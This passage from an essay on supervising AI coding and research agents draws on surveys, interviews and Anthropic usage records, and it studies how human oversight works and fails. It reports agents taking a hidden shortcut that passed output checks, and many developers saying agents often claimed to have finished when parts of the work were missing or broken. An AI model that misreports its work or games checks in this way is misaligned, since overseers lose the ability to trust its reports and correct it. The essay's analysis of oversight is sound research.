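Passi and Singh take this as evidence that checking outputs isn't enough. They are right about scientific claims, because other scientists need to know that the method was sound. But a better test of the results might also have worked for someone who only wants to know whether the agent is reliable. Running the same task on several videos would probably have exposed the shortcut once the fly with the most data in one of them was unusual.

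The laboratory's lead researcher had found a quick check that can replace a lot of reading in another task, in which the agent labels when a fly's leg is on the ground or swinging forward. He plotted the positions of the left and right front legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. If they don't, something has gone wrong early in the analysis.

But the plot can't reveal every error. The programming language Python starts counting at 0, while MATLAB starts at 1. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting for the difference, every label can end up one video frame away from the movement it describes. The program still runs without an error message, the legs still alternate, and the plot still looks plausible. Someone could catch this by comparing a few labels with the video frames.

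The team also argued about how much of the method to put in the instructions. The instruction "average each fly first" might have prevented the shortcut with the single fly. But a supervisor has to think of such details in advance, and once she has specified enough of them, she has done the interesting part of the work herself. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with sparse instructions, but detailed ones made the run more expensive.

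Reading everything afterwards is also unattractive. Passi and Singh describe a system of five cooperating agents that had to name the two birthplace cities of American presidents that are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

These cases were chosen because they are instructive, so they don't show how often agents take such shortcuts. The team was also evaluating agents, so it had reason to look closely at work that had already passed. A busy laboratory that only wanted the fly speeds might not have checked that work so closely.

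### Reading every line because you answer for it

Some developers refuse to take shortcuts when checking an agent's work, usually because other people rely on them. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues read and approved every line of an agent's code when it was going into a larger system. His colleagues had to make decisions in meetings and expected him to know exactly how it worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype whose design didn't matter.

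Well-known programmers have taken similar positions in public. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) quotes Armin Ronacher, who still reviews every line and considers himself responsible for how the code runs. Mitchell Hashimoto insists on a thorough manual review before anyone releases AI-written code. Simon Willison instead calls it a dereliction of duty to deliver code without proof that it works. A good test can provide that proof, so a person can accept full responsibility without reading every line. The paper also quotes a programmer who no longer reads much code.

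Responsibility can also be stressful. For *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026) interviewed 21 people at a Danish company that makes software for areas such as public health and taxation, about a year after it introduced AI tools. They report "accountability anxiety" among participants. Before people can answer for code they didn't write, they have to rebuild enough understanding of it, which makes checking a strain. The director of the company's AI program recruited the participants, knew who they were and was one of them, so some may have been reluctant to complain.

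Reading every line soon becomes impractical. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer who said that a week's code changes had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000. At Cohen's recommended limit of 500 lines an hour, reading that much code would take 20 to 40 hours. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of respondents agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with agents, yet 52% said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code.

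Even among these careful reviewers, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as running commands or connecting to outside services, without looking closely. The share among the other developers was 67%, a difference small enough to be chance. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited their agents' actions. One possible reason is that colleagues see the code but not the commands the agent ran to produce it. If so, making people accountable for a finished product won't necessarily make them careful about side effects.

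Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Of this group, 70% often did so for some type of action, compared with 43% of the others. Most of the gap remained when the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they did because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests.

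### Asking for proof with the result

An agent can save its supervisor some reading by submitting evidence with its work. The test results that the developer asked for are one example, and one respondent to Wu's survey wanted agents to test their work and explain the changes before asking for approval. Passi and Singh recommend letting people click part of an output to see the steps and reasons behind it.

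In the Magentic-UI experiment, people checked faster with a display that had such links, but they caught no more errors. The source of the evidence also matters. In Wu's survey, 41% of developers said that agents often claimed to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken. An agent's statement that all tests passed is therefore weaker evidence than a log written by the testing software. By the same reasoning, the office manager would learn almost nothing new from a screenshot of the finished spreadsheet.

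### Approving less and interrupting more

Usage records cover far more people than interviews and don't depend on memory. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses such records to examine how people supervised Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026, before auto mode became the default.

| Measure | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent could act without manual approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
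| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% | About 9% |

The experienced users in the first row had completed about 750 sessions. Anthropic concludes that people continue to oversee the agent as they gain experience, but by intervening when something goes wrong instead of approving each step. This is plausible and fits what developers say about themselves. But someone who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing, so she has less need to interrupt it. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and people who disliked the product had probably left long before then.

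People often interrupted for reasons other than catching mistakes. In a sample of 500,000, they were supplying missing technical information or corrections in 32% of cases. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. If experienced users have the same mix of reasons, they interrupt to inform or correct the agent in about 3% of turns. The records don't show how many of the other turns contained an error someone should have stopped.

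People object much more often after the agent has stopped than while it is working. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a separate collection of real coding sessions, users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns but objected to the finished turn after about 46% of their prompts.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, describes a typical session as about four turns, with the agent taking around ten actions after each prompt. The median turn in the earlier study lasted about 45 seconds. A developer who looks at the result after each turn is therefore checking the work about every ten actions, even without planned checkpoints, so checking results and using checkpoints overlap. They overlap less in the longest turns. By early 2026, one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, and after a turn that long the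 developer may have to find everything that went wrong from a single result.

In the same 400,000 sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and about 20% of the decisions about how to do it, so agents usually decide the kind of detail that went wrong in the fly experiment. Developers described a similar division of work in interviews.

### Whether supervising agents wears down the supervisor

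People can check selectively only if they can still recognize mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues argue that using agents gradually destroys this ability, or in their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". Supervisors lose practice because they stop doing the work themselves, and they approve things so often that approval becomes a habit. People who start a new kind of work with an agent may never learn to recognize mistakes in it.

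They add that the damage could extend to the agents, because developers often use people's approval to train or evaluate AI systems. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favor confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make the next supervisor's job harder.

Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people who relied on AI thought less critically, lost skills or became less vigilant, including early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They also cite the shortcuts that Dhanorkar and colleagues found. Much of this evidence is indirect. Writing an essay with a chatbot differs from supervising an agent, and a developer who trusts passing tests may lack time rather than skill. The interviews took place only once, so they can't show that anyone got worse. The sources also aren't fully independent,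 since Samir Passi co-wrote the interview study, the laboratory report and the paper by Mitchell and colleagues.

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* cites an experiment in which coding agents helped people complete a first task, but the people understood the code less well. When they later had to extend it without the agent, most of their advantage disappeared. Understanding one program less well is already a problem for a reviewer, but the experiment doesn't show a lasting loss of skill.

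In Anthropic's 400,000 sessions, an AI model rated how well each user understood the task. Novices reached a success backed by evidence, such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people rated intermediate or higher. Having a software job made much less difference (30% compared with 26% for other occupations). If skills do fade, an office manager may therefore lose much more by forgetting how expenses work than by never learning to program. The figures are only suggestive, because sessions in which the agent left an unnoticed defect would often have counted as successes.

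One objection to the argument is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for someone to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission to act partway through a plan that the person has to keep in mind. This explains why agents are harder to supervise, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it.

A stronger objection is that people can safely delegate routine work if they check the right actions. Anthropic argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, not approving every action. Its records partly support this. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, an AI model judged only 0.8% irreversible. A person who approved only those would get 8 requests per 1,000 actions and might have time to read them.

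Mitchell and colleagues would also save people's attention for decisions that need judgment, group related actions into one review, and let software check whatever it can. But they don't think this is enough, because even well-chosen checks don't give people practice and leave them with the hardest decisions, as Bainbridge warned in 1983. They therefore want supervisors to do the underlying work regularly without AI, and to write down their own view before they see the agent's.

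Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work, as airports do with X-ray images. A supervisor who misses them could take a break, switch to other tasks or get more training. This would show a firm what share of errors its supervisors miss, which interviews and usage records don't, at least for the kinds of error it thought to plant. But they warn that it is also a form of workplace surveillance, and that a firm could end up using the results to judge employees' performance.
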